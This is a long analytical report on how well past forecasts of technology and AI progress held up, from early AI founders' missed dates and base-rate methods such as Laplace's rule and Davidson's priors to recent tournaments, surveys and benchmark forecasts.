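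Forecasts more than eleven years ahead also tended to be too optimistic, with costs falling slightly less than expected. There were fewer data at these horizons, but overestimating progress is the error that matters most for the look-back argument.

The choice of technologies probably made the results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, so a technology that got cheaper for a decade and then more expensive could be dropped. About three quarters of the remaining 53 were chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, so those series ended before the oil crisis.

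Their forecast for solar panels is a newer test. Starting from $0.82 a watt in 2013, they expected the price to fall by about 10 percent a year and gave a 5 percent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. The simple formula, without carry-over, would have put that chance at about 1 percent. By 2024 panels sold on the world market for roughly 10 cents a watt. This was well below the central forecast of about 27 cents for that year, but within the 95 percent range, whose lower end was about 6 cents.

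Extrapolating the growth in solar energy use worked less well. Farmer and Lafond noted that the trend would take solar to 20 percent of energy consumption by 2027, but warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only a fraction of the energy people use.

### When the trend itself changes

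The model's most important omission is that the drift can change. The formula accounts for errors in measuring the drift, but it assumes that the true drift stays the same. Farmer and Lafond say that some of their series contained breaks in the drift, but that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The observed errors include the effects of these breaks, but only as an average over all 53 technologies.

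Averages can hide breaks in a trend, as clock speed shows. It rose about 29 percent a year from 1978 to 2004. Farmer and Lafond designed their model for costs, but applying it to clock speed gives an idea of how surprising the break was. Their data suggest a K of about 0.21 for a technology improving that fast. Even with carry-over, a forecaster using the model in 2004 would have given less than a 1 percent chance that clock speeds would be as low in 2023 as they were. More years of clock data would have made her more confident in the wrong forecast, but Kahng's slides, which were already two years old, would have given her good reasons to doubt it.

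## Missed dates and base rates in AI since 1956

### The founders' dates

The first people to set dates for human-level AI had almost no data, whereas chip makers had three decades of it and still overestimated clock speeds. Historians usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that he and Allen Newell expected that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and a computer would write music of "considerable aesthetic value". In the printed lecture, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle the whole range of human problems in a "visible future".

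Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had been writing programs that imitated human reasoning since the autumn of 1955, so they based their ten-year predictions on about two years of results. Their Logic Theorist proved theorems in symbolic logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, compared its current position with a goal and looked for steps that would reduce the difference. According to the section on Newell in *This Could Be Important*, these programs impressed people because reasoning had been considered the glory of human intelligence since Aristotle. Many early researchers also believed that whoever understood great chess would understand thought in general. Because machines seemed able to do the hard part already, the rest seemed close.

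The table lists some of the dates that followed. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker. Marvin Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
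| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | A machine far surpasses any person intellectually | 1984 to 2004 |

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion thirty years later than predicted. The broader forecasts failed too. Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date from 1978 to about 1994, a shift of about 16 years in eight. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his later career on the limitations that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

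Simon's 1960 forecast, which people often date to a 1965 reprint, is the most famous. Muehlhauser (2016) argues that it is milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do every job better, so Simon was still predicting that machines would be able to do these jobs. In another passage from 1960, he predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

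In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. This quotation deserves more doubt because Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher whom the reporter had visited complained that the reporter described demonstrations he had never seen.

### How typical the optimism was

Muehlhauser doubts that most early researchers shared these expectations, because the great majority of their publications contained no view on the pace of progress. Some well-placed people, such as John Pierce of Bell Labs, openly disagreed. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told Pierce that his picture of computers was static. Minsky offered bets on what machines would eventually read, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

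Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested on the same panel that translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer, one in which no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of a modern neural network, though in 1963 he expected little from simulated neurons for a decade or two. He also named two errors in extrapolation that lead people to expect too little. They assume linear progress when technology grows exponentially, and they extend familiar trends, so they predict faster trains but not the aeroplane.

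The earliest survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent in more than fifty. Machines had not reached that level in all areas by 2022, so the largest and most cautious group was the most accurate. However, the deadlines for the first predictions had already passed by 1972, and the survey can't show how the same people would have answered in 1960.

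### The cuts

Machine translation was the first area of AI to disappoint its funders. In 1966 a committee sponsored by three US government agencies reported that no computer had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. American funding for machine translation then largely ended. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for that research nearly disappeared as well. Funders who judged neural networks by their first decade abandoned the approach that today's leading systems use.

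In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He supported industrial automation and the study of the brain but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence to connect them. By one account, British support then ended at all but two universities. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* says the council commissioned the review to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory in Edinburgh. That same year, the US Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Missed AI forecasts therefore explain only part of the loss of funding.

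The cuts also did less damage than the usual story of an "AI winter" suggests. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the association as a whole grew by less than half over nine years. These figures measure interest, which can grow without progress in capability. Daniel Crevier, an AI historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, judged that an intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s.

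### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. The resulting dates were often fifty years apart. Only 34 of the 95 forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, but this was the most common horizon, and people have turned it into the saying that AI is always twenty years away.

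One explanation for the cluster is that predicting AI in twenty years makes researchers' work seem relevant and is unlikely to embarrass them before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another explanation, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

They also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same forecasts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a forecast rested on unexplained expert judgement, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were therefore counted in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were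 public.

Armstrong then counted the forecasts again by type of forecaster. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as people.

| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who chose to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, though the groups are small. Those working on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were optimists.

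In an edited version of the data, AI Impacts (2015) found that the six earliest forecasts all predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6 percent of the time, so the founders probably were unusually optimistic. Public statements also gave dates about ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, which may be partly because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

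Muehlhauser also cautions that 46 of the 65 forecasts in one version of the collection came from just three sources: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Most of the forecasts in the AI Impacts version were also made within twenty years of one another. The forecasts barely cover the generations in between, so they can't be used to show that every generation has put AI twenty years away.

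The predicted dates also don't give a useful hit rate, because only 15 of them had passed by 2012, all without human-level AI. A forecast made that year with the popular horizon of 16 to 25 years has a target date between 2028 and 2037.

### Looking back from 1986, 1996 and 2012

AI's founders extrapolated from a few early programs. Someone with thirty years of evidence could have argued from past change more carefully. The table gives a plain reading of the record at three dates.

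| Date | Previous thirty years | Plain expectation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | From a theorem prover to expert systems in business | More narrow programs with hand-written rules | A slump, then by 2016 neural networks that beat a top Go player |
| 1996 | From failed translation to dictation software and near-champion chess | Steady gains in separate skills | By 2026, single systems that converse, write code and prove theorems |
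| 2012 | From expert systems to usable speech recognition and translation | Human-level AI a century or more away | Most of the advance towards it within fourteen years |

In 1986 the evidence of progress in AI was commercial. An expert system, a program that applied rules taken from human specialists, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. A forecaster who extrapolated from those boom years would have been badly wrong, because the bubble burst and a Communications of the ACM column describes the aftermath as a "two-decade slump". A forecaster who extrapolated from the full thirty years since 1956 would have rightly concluded that human-level AI was not near, but would have expected the wrong methods to succeed.

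The forecaster of 1996 could also have measured computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a machine would need 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the brain. He based this on robot vision programs, which required about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of a human retina, and on the brain being about 100,000 times larger than the retina. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

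Yet the power available to a typical AI program had hardly changed for most of the previous thirty years. Computers became more efficient, but as funding fell, researchers bought more and cheaper ones, so each program still ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 (Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, makes an exception for chess). After that the figure doubled every year, which puts it at about 64 MIPS in 1996. The choice of window then has an enormous effect:

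- The whole thirty years show a 64-fold rise. Another 64-fold rise gives about 4,000 MIPS in 2026.
- The last six years show a doubling every year. Thirty more doublings give about 69 billion MIPS.

One AI chip now performs roughly 10^15 simple operations a second, or about a billion MIPS by a crude conversion. The long window's forecast is hundreds of thousands of times too low, and the short window's is about seventy times too high. Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows gave better forecasts of technology costs, but they assumed a fairly stable rate of change. In this case, the rate had changed in 1990 for a reason Moravec could identify.

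A critic in a discussion hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies objected that many researchers had chosen fields where progress was limited by the knowledge in their programs, so faster machines would not help much. The objection was reasonable in the 1990s. Since then, developers have used greater computing power to train models on huge collections of text, which has given the models much of the missing knowledge.

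In *AI Progress Estimate* (August 2012), Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI until 1993, tried a look-back argument that expressed past progress as a share of the whole task.

Hanson guessed that his part of the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. If a field covers a share f of the distance in T years, the time left at the same speed is

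T/f − T

Hanson asked other experienced researchers how far their own areas had moved toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. He used the areas as people had defined them twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick a new area because it had gone well. Most answers were 10 percent or less, though two researchers said computers had already matched people at constraint satisfaction, a kind of logical puzzle. At a steady pace, an area that covered 10 percent of the distance in twenty years would need another 180 years, and one that covered 5 percent would need another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

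At that speed AI would have covered only another 3.5 to 7 percent of the distance by 2026. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a program that described short videos in sentences, 27 percent of which judges rated true. Today's AI systems can do far more than that, so an estimate of 7 percent or less is hard to defend. Some of Hanson's later respondents noticed progress speeding up as it happened. In 2016 Henry Kautz put progress in language at 10 percent over twenty years but saw a clear acceleration in the last five.

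The method's results also depend heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020 based on Hanson's respondents, and 36 years based on a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. In the 2016 survey, answers from people with at least twenty years in their area imply 142 years, though there were only eight of them, and answers from those with less than ten years imply 24. This pattern makes sense if progress had sped up, because newcomers' careers covered only the fast years.

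Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that researchers said human-level AI was thirty or forty years away when asked directly, but their estimates of past progress implied it was centuries away.

All three plain readings missed the most important later development. The last two underestimated progress, whereas the founders had overestimated it. The three failures are not independent, because the same advance in neural networks made both the 1996 and the 2012 forecasts wrong.

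### From years of failure to a probability

A forecaster who distrusts estimates of progress can use only the number of years in which people have tried and failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of failing again next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of failing for k more years is a product in which most terms cancel:

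(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

The chance of at least one success in those k years is therefore

k/(n + k + 1)

If success means full automation of human work, counting from 1956 gives seventy years without success, and the chance of it within the next thirty is 30/101, or 30 percent. One could instead count from 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers turned to today's methods. That leaves fourteen years without success, and this change of start date alone raises the chance to 30/45, or 67 percent.

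This is the formula Alexander used for the chance that AI's current trend breaks, except for the 1 in the denominator. With 2012 as the starting year, it also gives about a 68 percent chance that the trend ends within thirty years. Both events look likely because the history is short, and the formula cannot show which will come first.

The formula also treats every kind of project alike. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished steady work, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs a new insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as a mathematical problem whose solution date nobody could predict. In 2012 it had been open for 153 years, so Laplace's rule gave an 8 percent chance of a proof within fourteen years. The rule would have given the same figure whether mathematicians were one idea away from a proof or had no promising approach.

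### Davidson's lower starting point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to AGI for the funder Open Philanthropy. He counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than a person doing the same work. When he counted failures from 1956, which gave 64 years without AGI, the rule put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20 percent. Counting from 1800 lowered the estimate to 7 percent, and counting from 2000 raised it to 43 percent.

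Davidson rejected these figures mainly because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, and ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly. The answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. The ten-year figure is 83 percent with two-year attempts and 99 percent with monthly attempts.

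The record since 1956 counts against Laplace's rule too. Under the rule, the chance of seventy straight years without AGI was only 1 in 71. A comment on the *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* illustrates this with a forecaster who starts out 80 percent confident in the rule and 20 percent confident that AGI is impossible. By 2020, the failures should have reduced her confidence in the rule to about 6 percent.

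Davidson's remedy was to choose a more realistic chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, the formula becomes

k/(N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. To choose N, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
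| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant. It included 11 successes that took a median of 75 years, but he adjusted for having picked successes. The second set an upper limit, because higher chances would imply an implausible number of transformative inventions each decade. He settled on 1 in 300, which gave 4 percent by 2036, and considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 plausible.

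His final estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18. It was higher because he also counted attempts by growth in research effort and in the computing power behind the largest systems. Both were rising fast, so the years before 2036 would contain many more attempts. He initially assigned a 10 percent chance to AGI being impossible.

The next table applies his formula to the thirty years from 2026, counting only calendar years.

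| Start date | Laplace | First-year chance 1 in 300 | First-year chance 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| 1956 | 30% | 8% | 15% |
| 2000 | 53% | 8% | 19% |
| 2012 | 67% | 9% | 21% |

In Davidson's version, the start date matters much less and the first-year chance matters more, because N is large compared with the years of failure. Full automation also includes physical work, which his definition of AGI leaves out, so his first-year chances may be too high for it.

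Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, lists the choice of reference classes among the inputs that matter most to the result. A reader of the LessWrong copy called the method useless, arguing that nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI would be. But a first-year chance of 1 in 300 can be interpreted without defining a first trial, since it is the same as an even chance of success within 299 years. Anyone who thinks the founders should have expected a shorter wait should choose a higher first-year chance.

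Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. The systems of 2026 are much more capable, so including that evidence now would lower the figures less and might raise them.

### Which past cases count

Supporters of base rates argue that people who study a project closely underestimate how long it will take, and that looking at comparable cases corrects for this. Hanson used his survey in this way. He also makes an argument that does not depend on the survey in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He expects progress to come in many small steps, so he thinks AI is unlikely to reach human level without much warning.

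Critics reply that a forecaster can choose the reference class that gives the answer she wants. Kurzweil grouped AI with chips, disks and networks, all of which had improved exponentially, and got 2029. Hanson grouped the coming decades of AI research with the previous two decades and got a century or more. Both classes seem reasonable, and neither forecaster could show from base rates alone that the other had chosen badly.

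Armstrong and Sotala proposed partially testing a historical pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. They thought Moore's law would have needed little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. A model by Hanson that predicts the next economic revolution from the dates of earlier ones did worse, because it conflicts with many plausible accounts of how those revolutions happened.

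Failed AI forecasts are another popular reference class. Muehlhauser had often heard the argument that people have always overhyped AI, so today's forecasts must be too optimistic as well. But the collection he examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, so most of the famous failures come from a few people in one early period. We should also expect failed forecasts before any success. Every forecast that a computer would become chess champion before 1997 was wrong, but those failures were not evidence that it wouldn't happen in 1997.

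Publishing several classes, as Davidson did, lets readers see how much the choice matters, but using each one still requires judgement. His most relevant class alone allowed first-year chances from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, which correspond to chances of 0.5 to 12 percent by 2036.

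## Forecasts of AI progress graded since 2022

The founders of AI gave dates but seldom probabilities, and people still argue about what some of their predictions meant. Since 2022, researchers have asked for numerical forecasts of how AI will do on named tests, with deadlines only a few years away. Most respondents underestimated AI's progress, which the founders had overestimated.

### The 2022 tournament

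From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about threats to humanity's survival. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were *superforecasters*, people who had done well in earlier forecasting contests. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

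By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows how likely each group had considered four AI results that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
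| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because better language models raised all four scores. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have given the combination a probability of 1 in 32,000. If the results had been fully dependent on one another, the combination could have been as likely as the least likely result, at 2.3 percent.

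The Olympiad question was also biased against cautious forecasters. Forecasters had to predict the year AI would win gold, so the question could be resolved by 2025 only if AI won early. If AI had needed until 2035, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would not yet get credit for their caution.

The same people expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times higher and the experts' was 60 times higher. A general tendency to expect too little change can't explain both these errors and the ones about AI. The older forecasts showed a similar split between information and physical technologies,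 except that the recent AI forecasts were too low.

### Forecasters against two simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two rules that required no judgement, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule, although both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

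The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

Specialists with months to argue and a reason to be accurate did not improve on trend extrapolation, which counts in its favor. But the comparison pools all 38 questions, and many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which both rules predict well. The no-change rule would have missed all four AI results in the table, so its good overall score must have come from other subjects. The trend rule's score may also have come from other subjects, so it does not show that a trend line would have beaten people on AI.

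Forecasters made similar errors in an earlier exercise that covered only AI. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from AI experts and superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the actual score was in the far tail of their predictions. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

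Researchers had already suggested that simple rules might forecast better than experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first of a series of surveys of AI researchers, cites a long study in which experts predicted politics less accurately than crude extrapolation did. The paper offers some hope that AI experts would do better, because performance in game-playing and computer vision had improved regularly enough for them to use the trends. It is easier to judge whether forecasters do use trends when they explain their answers.

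### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mostly through social media or the site's newsletter, and they could skip any question (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI reports that 73 percent had some experience in AI and that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents expected much faster AI progress than the public did.

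OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 percent and on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to 71.7 percent. The table uses the higher scores as its starting point and also shows how far off a forecast of no change would have been.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
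| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points | 9 points |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points | 48 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point | 17 points |
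| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

The respondents beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. They also beat it by a wide margin on revenue, but lost to it on public concern. This fits the explanation for the tournament's overall result, because the no-change rule is hard to beat on measures that change little.

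In their written reasons, the forecasters used the past in different ways. For revenue, many extended a trend of doubling or tripling each year. Their starting figure was slightly out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, so the forecasters had applied a sensible rule just as growth sped up.

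On Cybench, some respondents did not extend the trend. They argued that the tasks were hard but did not quantify the difficulty. Others thought companies would hold back high scores because a model good at security tasks might attract scrutiny. Extending the trend would probably have improved these forecasts. However, only a few dozen people gave reasons, and they may not be typical.

The respondents who overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores argued from past benchmarks that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. They expected about 90 percent, but progress slowed before scores got that high. On RE-Bench, people who relied on past rates of improvement still gave different forecasts, apparently because they took their rates from different data. A few predicted scores above the benchmark's theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

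The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of the dangers its own models pose. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating and a 65 percent chance for model autonomy, and it raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the median respondent had put the chance of that at only 30 percent. Epoch AI attributes this miss, on a question with no series of scores to extend, mainly to people underestimating how much a model could help non-experts.

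### Forecasts that AI overtook early

Since the summer of 2025, the same institute has run a standing panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with events fourteen months after he joined. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also above the panel's average. He expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year before that.

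In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). That increase, in under three weeks, was more than four fifths of the rise that experts expected by the end of the year.

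The errors were less one-sided than these cases suggest. A review in October 2026 could show that a forecast for the end of the year was too low, but not yet that it was too high, so any review before the deadline will find underestimates first. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because it was graded after the year ended. Its respondents' forecasts were still too low on four of the five benchmarks, though by tiny margins on two.

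Todd traces his errors to the window of past data he extrapolated from and the growth rule he applied. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would continue, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older trend. The faster trend continued. He had also thought of benchmark progress in percentage points gained, although at low scores a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both errors.

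Some forecasters did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, two of its writers estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. By July their preliminary figure was 75 percent. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, giving equal weight to each prediction, instead of each category, produced a median of 84 percent.

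The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, however. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd's figures.

In November the scenario's writers also changed their minds about research speed. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI was responsible for most of the gain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. Because these forecasts moved so far in three months, they offer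 little guidance about the 2050s.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The table shows the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform people at every task, if science continued without major disruption.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
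| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The first two dates come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and the last comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The latter reports a shift of 13 years since the previous year, which implies a 2022 figure of 2060. The estimate moved only slightly over the first six years, then by more than a decade in the following year, during which ChatGPT reached the public.

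None of these dates has passed, so nobody can grade the forecasts yet, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the combined forecast was an even chance by 2116. Machines that did every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too, yet these two nearly identical questions produced dates 69 years apart. Averaging thousands of answers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a wording effect that all the answers share.

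The surveys' predictions about particular achievements are easier to check. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the most recent survey with published results, from 2024. Todd reports that the respondents' median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date and less than two years after the survey.

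Other forecasts were closer but still too slow. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts on its standing panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Problem. The median answer was 60 percent by 2040, equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 percent a year over fifteen years. In June 2026, the median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though that question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so an announcement alone cannot settle it.

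A trend line would not have given the date either. FrontierMath scores were rising quickly, but the benchmark's problems have known answers, and Todd had thought a new proof might need a kind of insight it did not test. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Someone who extrapolated the scores correctly could still have made this mistake, because you can't tell from the scores what else a system can do.

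### When AI would match the best forecasters

Forecasting is itself a skill on which researchers test AI, and one published extrapolation can be set against guesses that people made about the same event. On a podcast in 2025, the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and Tyler Cowen thought one or two (Forecasting Research Institute). In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* drew a straight line instead. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, superforecasters had 0.081, and the models were improving by about 0.016 a year:

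(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years

The institute projected that the models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 it had concluded that they probably already had. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports 17 systems above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking, up from one shortly before. The institute's projection was too late by a few months, and Silver's guess by about a decade. The superforecasters' score was a demanding standard because it came from the median of a crowd's forecasts, and crowds usually forecast better than their individual members.

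The same method would have failed on a second contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of AI forecasters against professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus, where zero is a tie:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
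| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

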